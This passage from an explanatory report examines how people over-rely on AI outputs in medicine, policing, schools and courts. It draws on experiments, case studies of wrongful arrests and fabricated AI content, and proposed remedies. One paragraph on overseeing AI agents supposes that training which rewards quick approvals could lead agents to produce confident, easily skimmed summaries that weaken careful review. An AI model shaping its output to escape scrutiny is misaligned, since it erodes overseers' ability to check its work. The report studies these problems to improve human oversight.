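Whether AI helps seems to depend on the kind of task. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. By contrast, in Goh and colleagues' trial, a language model barely improved physicians' scores, although the model alone scored much higher than they did.

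This pattern is plausible, but a single researcher chose the studies for the review, and its only evidence on open-ended diagnosis is that one trial with an older model. If the pattern holds, the formula may explain why. When software marks a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor can look at it and decide within seconds whether it is a growth, so it is easy to accept a right output and reject a wrong one. Doctors can't check a proposed diagnosis for a complicated case that quickly, so a doctor who disagrees with the software has little way of knowing which of them is wrong.

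A person can also contribute by knowing something the AI does not. Allegheny's call screeners had such knowledge, as did the Dutch clinician, who knew about the patient's test. In the simulated inbox, the warning signs were in the messages, so the doctors had little advantage over the AI except their training.

Whether a team does better than its members alone also depends on their relative ability. If the AI is much better than the person at everything the task requires, the person's overrides will mostly be mistakes, and accepting the AI's output will give the most accurate results. If the two are about equally good and make different errors, each can correct the other, provided the person can tell which of them is wrong. Models have improved quickly, so a team that was more accurate than its AI alone two years ago may now be less accurate.

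The order of the steps can also change the result. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study of diagnosis in which doctors and ChatGPT together did better than either alone, but only when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave the second opinion. When the doctor went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. The Swedish radiologists also saw the AI's score before they began. These findings are in tension with commit-first review, which is meant to protect people from wrong advice. Whether an early output helps or harms may depend on how good the person is at checking it, but no study here tested that directly.

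Finally, how well people do alone can change after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas fell from 28.4% before their hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the decline. But if AI use caused it, a hospital that switches its AI off for a month to measure the benefit will overestimate it, because its doctors will do worse without the AI than they did before they had it.

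## How did meaning shift in documented failures?

Few experiments follow an AI output through several people to a real decision, but court papers and official inquiries sometimes do. In the failures described here, the output became a firmer claim within a few hand-offs. Each organisation had a check that should have stopped the error, but these checks failed for various reasons, not only deference to a machine.

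### How an investigative lead became a "hit"

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In January 2020, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for the theft in front of his two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial-recognition match.

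Williams's lawsuit left an unusually full record. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) sets out his allegations. The City of Detroit admitted some of them and denied most in its *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023). Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief whom Williams's side paid as an expert witness, reviewed the depositions and case files for the *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023).

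In March 2019, a detective sent a still from the shop's security footage to a police analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. They ran a facial-recognition search and sent back an "Investigative Lead Report" naming Williams. A notice in capital letters warned that the report was "not a positive identification" and did not amount to probable cause, the standard of evidence police need for an arrest. The city admitted that the report carried this notice.

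At the first hand-off, the report therefore kept the hedge but left out most of the evidence behind the lead. It gave no confidence score and listed no other candidates, and the city admitted that its police never asked for either. According to Tarrant, the state police had rated the image "poor", and Williams had come up as a possible candidate in only one of the three photo galleries their examiners viewed. The match was to an expired driving licence. The complaint alleges that the state also held his current licence photo, which had not come up as a likely match.

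This kind of uncertainty absorption was routine in Detroit. A city analyst testified that analysts sent the detective only the candidate they judged best from the software's list, or none. The unit's manager had to ask the state police what a similarity score meant.

A detective with five weeks' experience and no training for the role took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show photos to employees who had been in the shop, but the company did not want to force its staff to appear in court. He then turned to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the footage, and she picked Williams from a six-photo lineup. Tarrant reports that the contractor already knew facial recognition had produced a suspect, and that she compared a still from the footage with the photos in the lineup.

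The contractor's choice added almost no evidence, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because his photo resembled the man in the footage, and the lineup tested the same resemblance. According to the complaint, Detroit's then police chief later said the technology, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. If we take that rough figure at face value, a lead had a 4% chance of being right. Suppose the contractor would pick the software's candidate 90% of the time if he was the thief and 80% of the time if he was an innocent lookalike. Her choice would then raise the chance from 4% to about 4.5%.

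The detective wrote a warrant request the same day. According to the complaint, he wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams". The city denied the paragraph containing this quotation, without explaining which part was wrong. Tarrant quotes another line, in which the detective wrote that the contractor had "seen the suspect Mr. Williams in the watch area take five watches". The request mentioned that she had reviewed video, and an attached report described her as witnessing the theft "on CCTV", but a prosecutor or magistrate could easily have taken her for an eyewitness.

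The second version of the report also left out the employees who could have identified the thief. The store manager's original report named two who had dealt with him. The contractor wrote the second version in July 2019, naming no employees and describing her own review of the footage.

Three people then approved the request. The complaint alleges that the first was a sergeant from the timekeeping office with no investigative experience, who signed because the detective's supervisors were all out. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it next, but the detective sent neither of them the video. If this is right, the later approvals gave the claim more authority but added no information about it.

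The claim against Williams kept growing after the magistrate had signed, as the contractor emailed a university police force and wrongly identified him as a repeat offender responsible for thefts worth $15,000. According to the complaint, officers realised he was not the thief only when he held a picture of the thief next to his face in an interrogation room.

The case was dismissed after a settlement, so no court ruled on the disputed facts (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the settlement bars Detroit police from arresting people based solely on facial-recognition results or on photo lineups resulting from a facial-recognition search. The lineup rule matters because even a real eyewitness may pick an innocent man if software selected him for looking like the thief.

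### How a face search became "a credible source"

The request for a warrant to arrest Williams mentioned facial recognition, but the request in a later case did not. In November 2022, police in Georgia stopped Randal Quran Reid and arrested him on suspicion of stealing designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail.

According to Biometric Update, a Louisiana detective identified Reid with Clearview AI, a commercial facial-recognition tool, and had no other basis for suspecting him. In his affidavit, the detective wrote that a "credible source" had advised him that Reid was one of the suspects. He added that Reid's driving-licence photo appeared to match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Black plaintiffs over misidentification by facial recognition grow* (2023). As in Detroit, this comparison only tested the resemblance that had led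 the software to Reid. The Marshall Project (2023) reported that none of the documents behind the arrest, including the warrant a judge signed, mentioned facial recognition.

A judge who reads "credible source" instead of "hit" will probably think of a human informant and ask, if anything, how that person knows Reid, rather than how good the image was. The officers in Georgia were even further removed from the image, since they needed only a valid warrant. Reid's lawsuit ended in 2025 with a $200,000 settlement.

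### A cancelled alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use software from a company called Omnilert to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what happened next:

| Time | Event |
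|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software issues an alert for human review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a county police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet.

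Three people reviewed the alert and correctly overruled it within two minutes. But the software also notifies principals and safety assistants in the building, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school system says these messages are for awareness only and that the same staff receive cancellations. The Banner reports that the principal did not know the reviewers had cleared the alert, although eleven minutes had passed. She made her call without going through them.

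In this chain, "for review" meant that nobody had yet confirmed a gun. By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a person with a weapon. The officers evidently learned at some point that software was involved, since WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of them doubting it. One of the three reviewers worked for the county police, so someone in the same force already knew there was no gun.

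School officials and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the technology's job is to flag possible guns for human review. Maryland's inspector general for education found no sign of bias and recommended more training with the technology, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general also found that the student's hand movement, not the packet, had looked threatening.

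Better training might have led the principal to contact the central office first, as the school system expects. But if people who can call the police receive an alert before anyone has reviewed it, the review is in effect optional. One reason to tell the principal at once is that two minutes would matter a great deal if the gun were real. But every cancellation then has to reach everyone who received the alert before any of them acts on the alert.

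### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a group that advises Birmingham's city council on stadium safety decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's report to the group referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, according to Firstpost. That match never took place. Someone in the force had got the information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

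Anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures and found within a minute that the match had not taken place. The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs that examines policing, concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence". The safety group's members received the claim as police intelligence, and they would normally expect the police to have checked it.

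The committee then asked where the match had come from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. Commsrisk reports that one questioner asked whether the information came from Google's AI results and was told it was a basic search.

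This was the right question, but Guildford did not know the answer. In January 2026, he wrote to the committee that he had just learned of Copilot's role while the force was preparing its response to an official inspection. PC Gamer quotes the letter, in which he says he and his assistant chief constable had both believed otherwise until that Friday. Asking the most senior person in a chain about a source will not help if nobody recorded the source at the start.

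Andy Cooke's role was chief inspector of constabulary, and he carried out the inspection, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He considered the force's record-keeping "poor" and its validation of intelligence a "significant concern", according to the home secretary's account in *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police* (Mahmood, 2026).

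The missing records mattered most for the force's account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024, which the committee found was the "tipping point" for the ban. Police in Birmingham said that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities, which Dutch police denied. The force said its account came from a conversation with Dutch police, but the handwritten notes of that conversation had been destroyed. The committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had come from a Copilot query. Without the notes, it is hard to establish which claims came from a Dutch officer and which came from Copilot.

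The invented match therefore probably did not decide the outcome. The force also had real intelligence that the fixture was high-risk, including reports that some local people planned to "arm themselves". Cooke attributed the force's handling of the evidence to confirmation bias, and the committee agreed. If officers already regarded the visiting fans as unusually dangerous, a story of earlier trouble would have seemed plausible and not worth checking. They might have accepted a false newspaper story just as uncritically.

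The Jewish Chronicle reports that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI only weeks before the match appeared in the intelligence report. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which investigates complaints against the police, wrote to the committee in August 2026 about its own investigation of the officers involved.

### Invented quotations in two judges' orders

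In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders with errors that their staff had introduced by using AI. Both judges explained the errors in letters after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about them.

The first order, dated 30 June, allowed investors to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The judge, Neals (2025), writes that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. According to Grassley (2025), the company's lawyers found that the order contained statements wrongly attributed to the defendants, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and incorrect case outcomes.

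The second order, dated 20 July, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on the teaching of diversity in schools. Wingate (2025), the judge who issued it, writes that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". The Washington Times (2025) reports that the order attributed invented text to the state law and named people who were not parties to the case.

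Both courts' procedures called for several rounds of draft review, including citation checks, which might have caught these errors. Each judge writes that his staff put an early draft on the public record before this review took place. Neither letter explains how that happened, and both are the judges' own accounts of a mistake in their offices.

The review also might not have caught every error. A citation check should reveal that a quotation does not appear in the cited decision, but someone would have to compare the draft with the company's documents to find that the company never made a statement. A reviewer who checked only the case law could have approved the part of the order containing that statement.

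The errors came to light because the losing side read the orders closely. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the first order, and Mississippi's lawyers raised the errors in the second soon enough for the judge to replace it after three days. CorMedix's lawyers knew what their own clients had said, which the judge's staff did not.

When a party's lawyer introduces a bad citation, the other side and the judge's clerks can catch it before the judge decides. A former federal judge, interviewed in an article published by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said that long before AI, lawyers would cite documents that did not support their arguments, and opponents or clerks would sometimes notice. But when the judge's own staff makes an error, the other side sees it only after the court has issued it in an order.

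The role of AI then nearly disappeared from the record. CorMedix's lawyers did not mention AI in their letter, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals's corrected opinion reached the same result, with a footnote about a "preliminary draft" that the court had issued inadvertently. Wingate at first called his order's mistakes "clerical", and later explained that he meant a failure to confirm facts, not errors in legal reasoning. Someone reading only the court files would have learned that there were mistakes, but not that both judges' staff had made them in a similar way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* made the explanations public in October.

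### Deference to AI or poor communication?

The cases have a similar pattern of lost hedges and sources, but the checks failed for different reasons:

| Case | AI output | What it became | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | A possible match, marked as a lead only | A "hit" and then an arrest | The lineup tested the same resemblance as the software |
| Louisiana | A facial-recognition match | Advice from a "credible source" | The judge's paperwork did not mention the software |
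| Baltimore County | An alert for review | A person with a weapon | The principal did not know about the cancellation |
| West Midlands | A match that never happened | Police intelligence | Nobody looked up the fixture |
| Federal courts | Invented quotations and legal text | Court orders | Staff issued the drafts before the review |

Imagining that a colleague had made the same mistake helps separate deference to AI from an ordinary failure of communication. If a security guard had mistaken the crisps for a gun and a supervisor had corrected the guard without telling the principal, she would probably have made the same call. Nobody in the published timeline trusted the software over contrary evidence they knew about. The reviewers rejected its output, and the principal did not have a message that others had.

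The senior officers in the West Midlands could not have deferred to AI either, because they relied on a colleague's work and thought the information came from an ordinary web search. Whoever used Copilot may have trusted it too much, but that person's reasoning is not public. The law student and the clerk may also have trusted AI too much, but their reasoning is not public either. Each evidently put unverified AI material into a draft, which is over-reliance. They may have believed the material, or they may have assumed that a later reviewer would check it, which is closer to social loafing.

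The Detroit case comes closest to automation bias in the strict sense, because the detective could have found contrary evidence by asking about the quality of the image or interviewing Williams before arresting him. He testified that he considered a facial-recognition lead and a witness's identification enough for an arrest. James White, Detroit's police chief in 2024, also thought that officers had relied too heavily on such leads, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But much of what Tarrant criticises, such as showing a lineup to someone who had not seen the crime, would have been bad police work after any tip. The detective's supervisor, who knew there was no eyewitness, also let the case go ahead under pressure from the contractor.

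A warning that AI makes mistakes might have stopped the law student. It would not have helped the principal, who needed to know about the cancellation, or Guildford, who needed to know that AI was involved.

Even where the later failure was one of communication, AI contributed an unusual kind of error: Copilot and ChatGPT can produce a fictitious football match or quotation in the same form as a real one. When people search the web for a match and report what they found, their colleagues assume that the match at least took place. Similarly, a lawyer's bad citation used to be mostly a real document that did not support the argument. Colleagues who are used to checking whether information is relevant may not think to check whether it was made up.

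### What failures cannot show about frequency

These cases were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often such chains fail. At the time of the Detroit settlement in 2024, there were seven known wrongful arrests in the US after facial-recognition searches, three of them by Detroit police. Seven would be 0.7% of 1,000 arrests made after such searches but only 0.007% of 100,000, so the count alone doesn't establish a rate. It also doesn't establish that Detroit's police were worse than others, because lawsuits there may have made their mistakes easier to find.

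The number of known failures is also a minimum. Reid's arrest papers did not mention facial recognition, and a defendant with similar papers and no good lawyer might never learn that software had identified him. The West Midlands error came to light partly because it concerned a public event that anyone could look up. If Copilot had exaggerated the size of a real disturbance, the claim would have been much harder to disprove. Military failures may be missing because armed forces often keep their inquiries secret.

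We also can't establish from failures alone that losing a hedge or a source causes bad decisions. Suppose that 80% of all police summaries leave out where a claim came from, and that most of those summaries are accurate. We would then expect 80% of failed cases to have a missing source even if the omission made no difference. Researchers would have to compare failures with similar cases that ended well, but hardly anyone writes official reports about those. For example, a false alert in Baltimore County would not make the news if reviewers cancelled it and nobody else acted on it.

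People who write about a failure know how it ended. The warning on Williams's lead report, for example, looks decisive in hindsight, but a detective who sees the same notice on every report may stop reading it. Some accounts also come from people with an interest in how others see the events, including a paid expert and two judges explaining their own offices' mistakes.

Case reports can still prove that a failure is possible. The Detroit case shows that people can treat a lead as an identification despite a prominent disclaimer, and the Baltimore County case shows that a correct human review is not always sufficient.

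To estimate how often chains fail, researchers need to start from every use of a system, not just the known disasters. Detroit's settlement comes close to this by requiring an audit of all cases since 2017 in which its police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could count sound warrants as well as unsound ones, but it would miss any case in which an officer left the use of the technology out of the file, as happened in Louisiana.

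## Which changes to a chain reduce over-reliance?

The best-tested changes target the first person who reads the AI's output. Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's output, and making the AI's mistakes easy to see, have reduced over-reliance in some experiments but not in others. There is less evidence for changes to hand-offs and to how organisations run reviews, and much of it comes from work without AI.

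Any of these changes can also lower accuracy, because it may make people slower to accept correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

### Recording a judgement first

Commit-first review keeps the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for the person's own thinking. If the two answers differ, the person has a reason to look at the case again. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it in an often-cited experiment. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times in four. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing conditions, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

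| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better than either group on the meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

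Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals, though this could be chance. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had shifted by the same amounts, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by almost four percentage points. (People might well behave differently with a better AI.)

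The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who got the whole task right, including choosing a replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Commit-first review may therefore be least effective for the staff who most need it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The trial involved 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first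 scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was a significant difference.

Committing first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. The trial was also a weak test of commit-first review, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors in its advice.

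Everett and colleagues found an unexpected problem with having doctors commit to an answer first. Doctors in that group pasted their own diagnoses into the AI along with the case, although the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the diagnoses that doctors had reached on their own only 3% of the time. The AI could therefore appear to support a doctor's wrong diagnosis by repeating it. A simple remedy is to record the doctor's first judgement where the AI cannot read it until the AI has given its own.

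Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not stop people from abandoning a correct one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer 17 times. Every physician committed first, so the experiment cannot show whether more would have abandoned correct answers otherwise.

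In some trials, forcing did not protect against over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sounds trial, physicians who committed to an answer first scored lower than the others once the AI was always wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing makes automation bias worse.

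Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may help mainly when people can work out who is right after a disagreement, which would help explain why these results differ. People judging a plate of food can look again and find the rice, but people predicting violence have only their earlier guess to compare with the AI's, and may reasonably abandon it. None of these trials tested this explanation directly.

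Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output may not stop a doctor from over-relying on it, but the record still shows a later reader what the doctor thought before the AI could influence them.

### Explanations that expose a mistake

Many designers expect people to spot bad advice more easily if the AI gives its reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people to judge whether product reviews from two sets were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

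Adding explanations to a confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer review task, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the sentence behind its prediction. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On two of the tasks, they lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. The exception was a set of book reviews where most people could see the AI's mistakes.

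Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier. They ran five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to solve mazes with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

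The line reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a route unaided was slow, but made no measurable difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to work through them step by step. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer.

The maze results are consistent with those of Bansal and colleagues, because a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, while a highlighted sentence only shows what the AI paid attention to. Most explanations in real work are more like the highlighted sentence. A language model's explanation is usually prose, which takes effort to check and may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered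 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

To examine how explanations might cause harm, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced it. Participants averaged about one negative consultation each.

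People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent had fewer negative consultations. Transparency therefore seems to help people notice errors but also to give them reasons to stop looking. The harmful association was larger, so perceived transparency was associated with more negative consultations overall.

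But this doesn't establish that explanations caused more negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues randomised who saw explanations but couldn't randomise who found the AI transparent. The correlation between seeing explanations and making negative consultations was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The AI was also right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. People might respond differently to explanations from a more accurate AI.

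The most useful explanation is therefore one the reader can check in seconds. On an X-ray, for example, a mark on the suspicious area is likely to help more than a paragraph about why it is suspicious.

### What a hand-off should carry

A later reader cannot check an output that never arrives, so the remedies at a hand-off mostly concern what the message contains.

The simplest change is to put the numerical probability beside the word that describes it, which helped readers of the climate panel's reports. On the US intelligence scale, "unlikely" covers chances both above and below 25%, so a consultant who treats pneumonia at a 25% chance or higher cannot tell from the word alone whether to treat. With "unlikely (30%)", the consultant would know to treat.

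Confidence scores can also help people choose which answers to check. In each set of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI was wrong about eight, and seven of those errors were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores. A reader with the scores could cover nearly all of the errors by checking half of the answers, while a reader with only the answers would have to check all 50.

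This works only if the scores are reliable. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted theirs to match observed frequencies, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that computing reliable uncertainty is harder for language models than for earlier systems. A wrong estimate can also mislead people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. More advanced residents were misled less than beginners. The number should therefore appear with its known limits, such as a type of image on which the software does badly.

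Fixed fields can keep those limits from disappearing. A missing hedge is easy to overlook in free text, but an empty box labelled "confidence" is obvious. Hospitals already use handover forms with set headings, and adding boxes for an AI's score and limits would be a small change. But these forms are for what clinicians tell each other, and a better handover between people doesn't show that a consultant would use an AI's score. Staff can also fill in a box without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs. If the software filled in the box, it would save time and avoid copying errors, but staff would still have to read it.

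A link to the original output lets a later reader recover what a summary left out. It can also show changes made after a message was copied. If the principal in Baltimore County had opened a live record of the gun alert, she could have seen that reviewers had cancelled it.

But people can give a source too much weight. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source that the AI cited supported its answer:

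| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

The last figure comes from only 23 cases, and the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing sources, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians also had good reason to take sources seriously. When most of the physicians who rated a question found that a source supported the AI, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found none. Sources made the physicians' reliance on the AI more accurate on average, but left them highly vulnerable to wrong answers that a source seemed to support.

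Those links led to medical literature, whereas a link in a handover note would lead to the AI's own report. The consultant could use that report to confirm that the software's wording was "cannot exclude", but not to check whether the patient had pneumonia, so the note should also link to the X-ray.

Labels for AI-produced text are harder to get right because people respond to them inconsistently. An AI label made people discount medical advice but made Greek teachers defer more to a harsh grade. Senders also have a reason to omit the label, since people trust them less when they disclose AI use.

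A specific label is more useful than "produced with AI". For example, "The AI chose yield per hectare; the analyst did not test other measures" would have shown the farming cooperative's board what to ask next. Software can add some of this information automatically, without relying on people to remember where an idea came from, but it cannot easily record that a doctor's sentence started as an AI's suggestion. None of the labelling experiments above followed a label through several hand-offs.

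### Checking whether reviewers still catch errors

Planted errors show whether reviewers are catching mistakes, and they make possible the individual feedback that counters social loafing.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate on real errors is slow. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer has to read about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors, and nobody may ever discover the ones the reviewer missed. Planting 20 errors is much faster but gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of the 20, the observed catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but too few to rank colleagues.

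Planted errors take time to review, and staff must remove them before anyone acts on them. They should also resemble the errors the system makes. A hospital that plants only false statements will not learn whether its staff notice a missing hedge.

Feedback on real outcomes, which may have helped the radiologists in the Swedish trial, shows people how good their own judgement is compared with the AI's. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and this pushed people in different directions. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice into account after two wrong answers. Another, having made several mistakes alone, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time". (Marvin was the AI.)

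Neither response distinguished good answers from bad ones. Seeing outcomes teaches people how much to trust a system in general, but they may need many more cases to learn where it fails. The feedback is also incomplete if it covers only cases that someone acted on.

The experiments with countdowns and shorter sessions gave little support for workload limits as a remedy for over-reliance, although such limits are easy to justify. Their drawback is clearer than their benefit. At the software company where pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half, keeping each reviewer's load constant would have required twice as many reviewers or accepting half as many changes.

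How well training works depends on its content. Planted errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course, and training two-person crews about automation bias reduced only their commission errors. Letting people experience the system's failures, as in Bahner and colleagues' experiments, is more promising. Practice cases with realistic errors would be easy to add, though staff may learn to spot only the errors they have practised on.

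### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

An AI agent can take many steps before anyone sees a result, so a person who must approve each step may soon approve them all without reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They use research on automation and attention to propose many countermeasures, but did not test them together.

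Some proposals change what the overseer sees. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, or stop before a consequential action and offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Before an important approval, the screen could show the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Machines could check whatever needs no judgement, leaving people more time for the rest.

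Other proposals concern the organisation. Overseers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they could still judge it. Nobody would approve work they stood to benefit from. Managers would plant errors, and an overseer who missed one might need a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether overseers approve more quickly over time without rejecting more.

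They acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look suspicious can leave the window open for another minute. They also warn that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, a problem that is more serious given how they say agents are trained. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful oversight even harder.

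*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points, because they cannot approve every action in a long chain. It also supports relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This sensibly saves effort, but a good record also leads people to stop checking. An organisation that relaxes approvals should therefore keep planting errors in the cases that people still review.

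### The X-ray example with these changes

The fictional hospital could apply several of these measures without new technology. The messages might then read as follows:

| Step | Original message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Software's report | 0.30, cannot exclude pneumonia | Pneumonia 30%: about 30 of 100 past patients with this score had it. Suspicious area marked. Less reliable on portable X-rays. |
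| Junior doctor's record | AI flags pneumonia | My estimate before seeing the AI: 15%. AI: 30%. My estimate now: 25%. Blood tests not back. |
| Handover note | Pneumonia | Pneumonia possible, 25% (doctor's estimate after an AI score of 30% on the same X-ray). Check blood tests. Link to X-ray and AI report. |
| Consultant's decision | Antibiotics for pneumonia | Pneumonia 25% overnight; blood tests now normal. No antibiotics yet. Review this afternoon. |

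The junior doctor's first estimate is on record, so the hospital can later check whether the software tends to improve or worsen such estimates. The consultant can see from the words "on the same X-ray" that the doctor's opinion and the AI's score should not be counted as two separate findings. The consultant also knows which result is still missing and can look at the marked area in a few seconds.

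The consultant still decides what to do, and might read the same note about a frailer patient and prescribe antibiotics at once. The new messages also take longer to write and read. If committing first added 92 seconds per patient, as it did for the doctors who followed the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial, a ward with 30 such patients would need another 46 minutes. Committing first should take less time for an X-ray than for a full diagnostic case, but the hospital might still reserve it for patients whose treatment depends on the result.

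The notes would also have to change for patients the software does not flag. "AI: nothing flagged" would become "AI score 30%, below the 50% alert level; pneumonia not ruled out", so the consultant would still have a reason to consider the lungs when looking for the cause of the fever.

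## What do laws require of the people in the chain?

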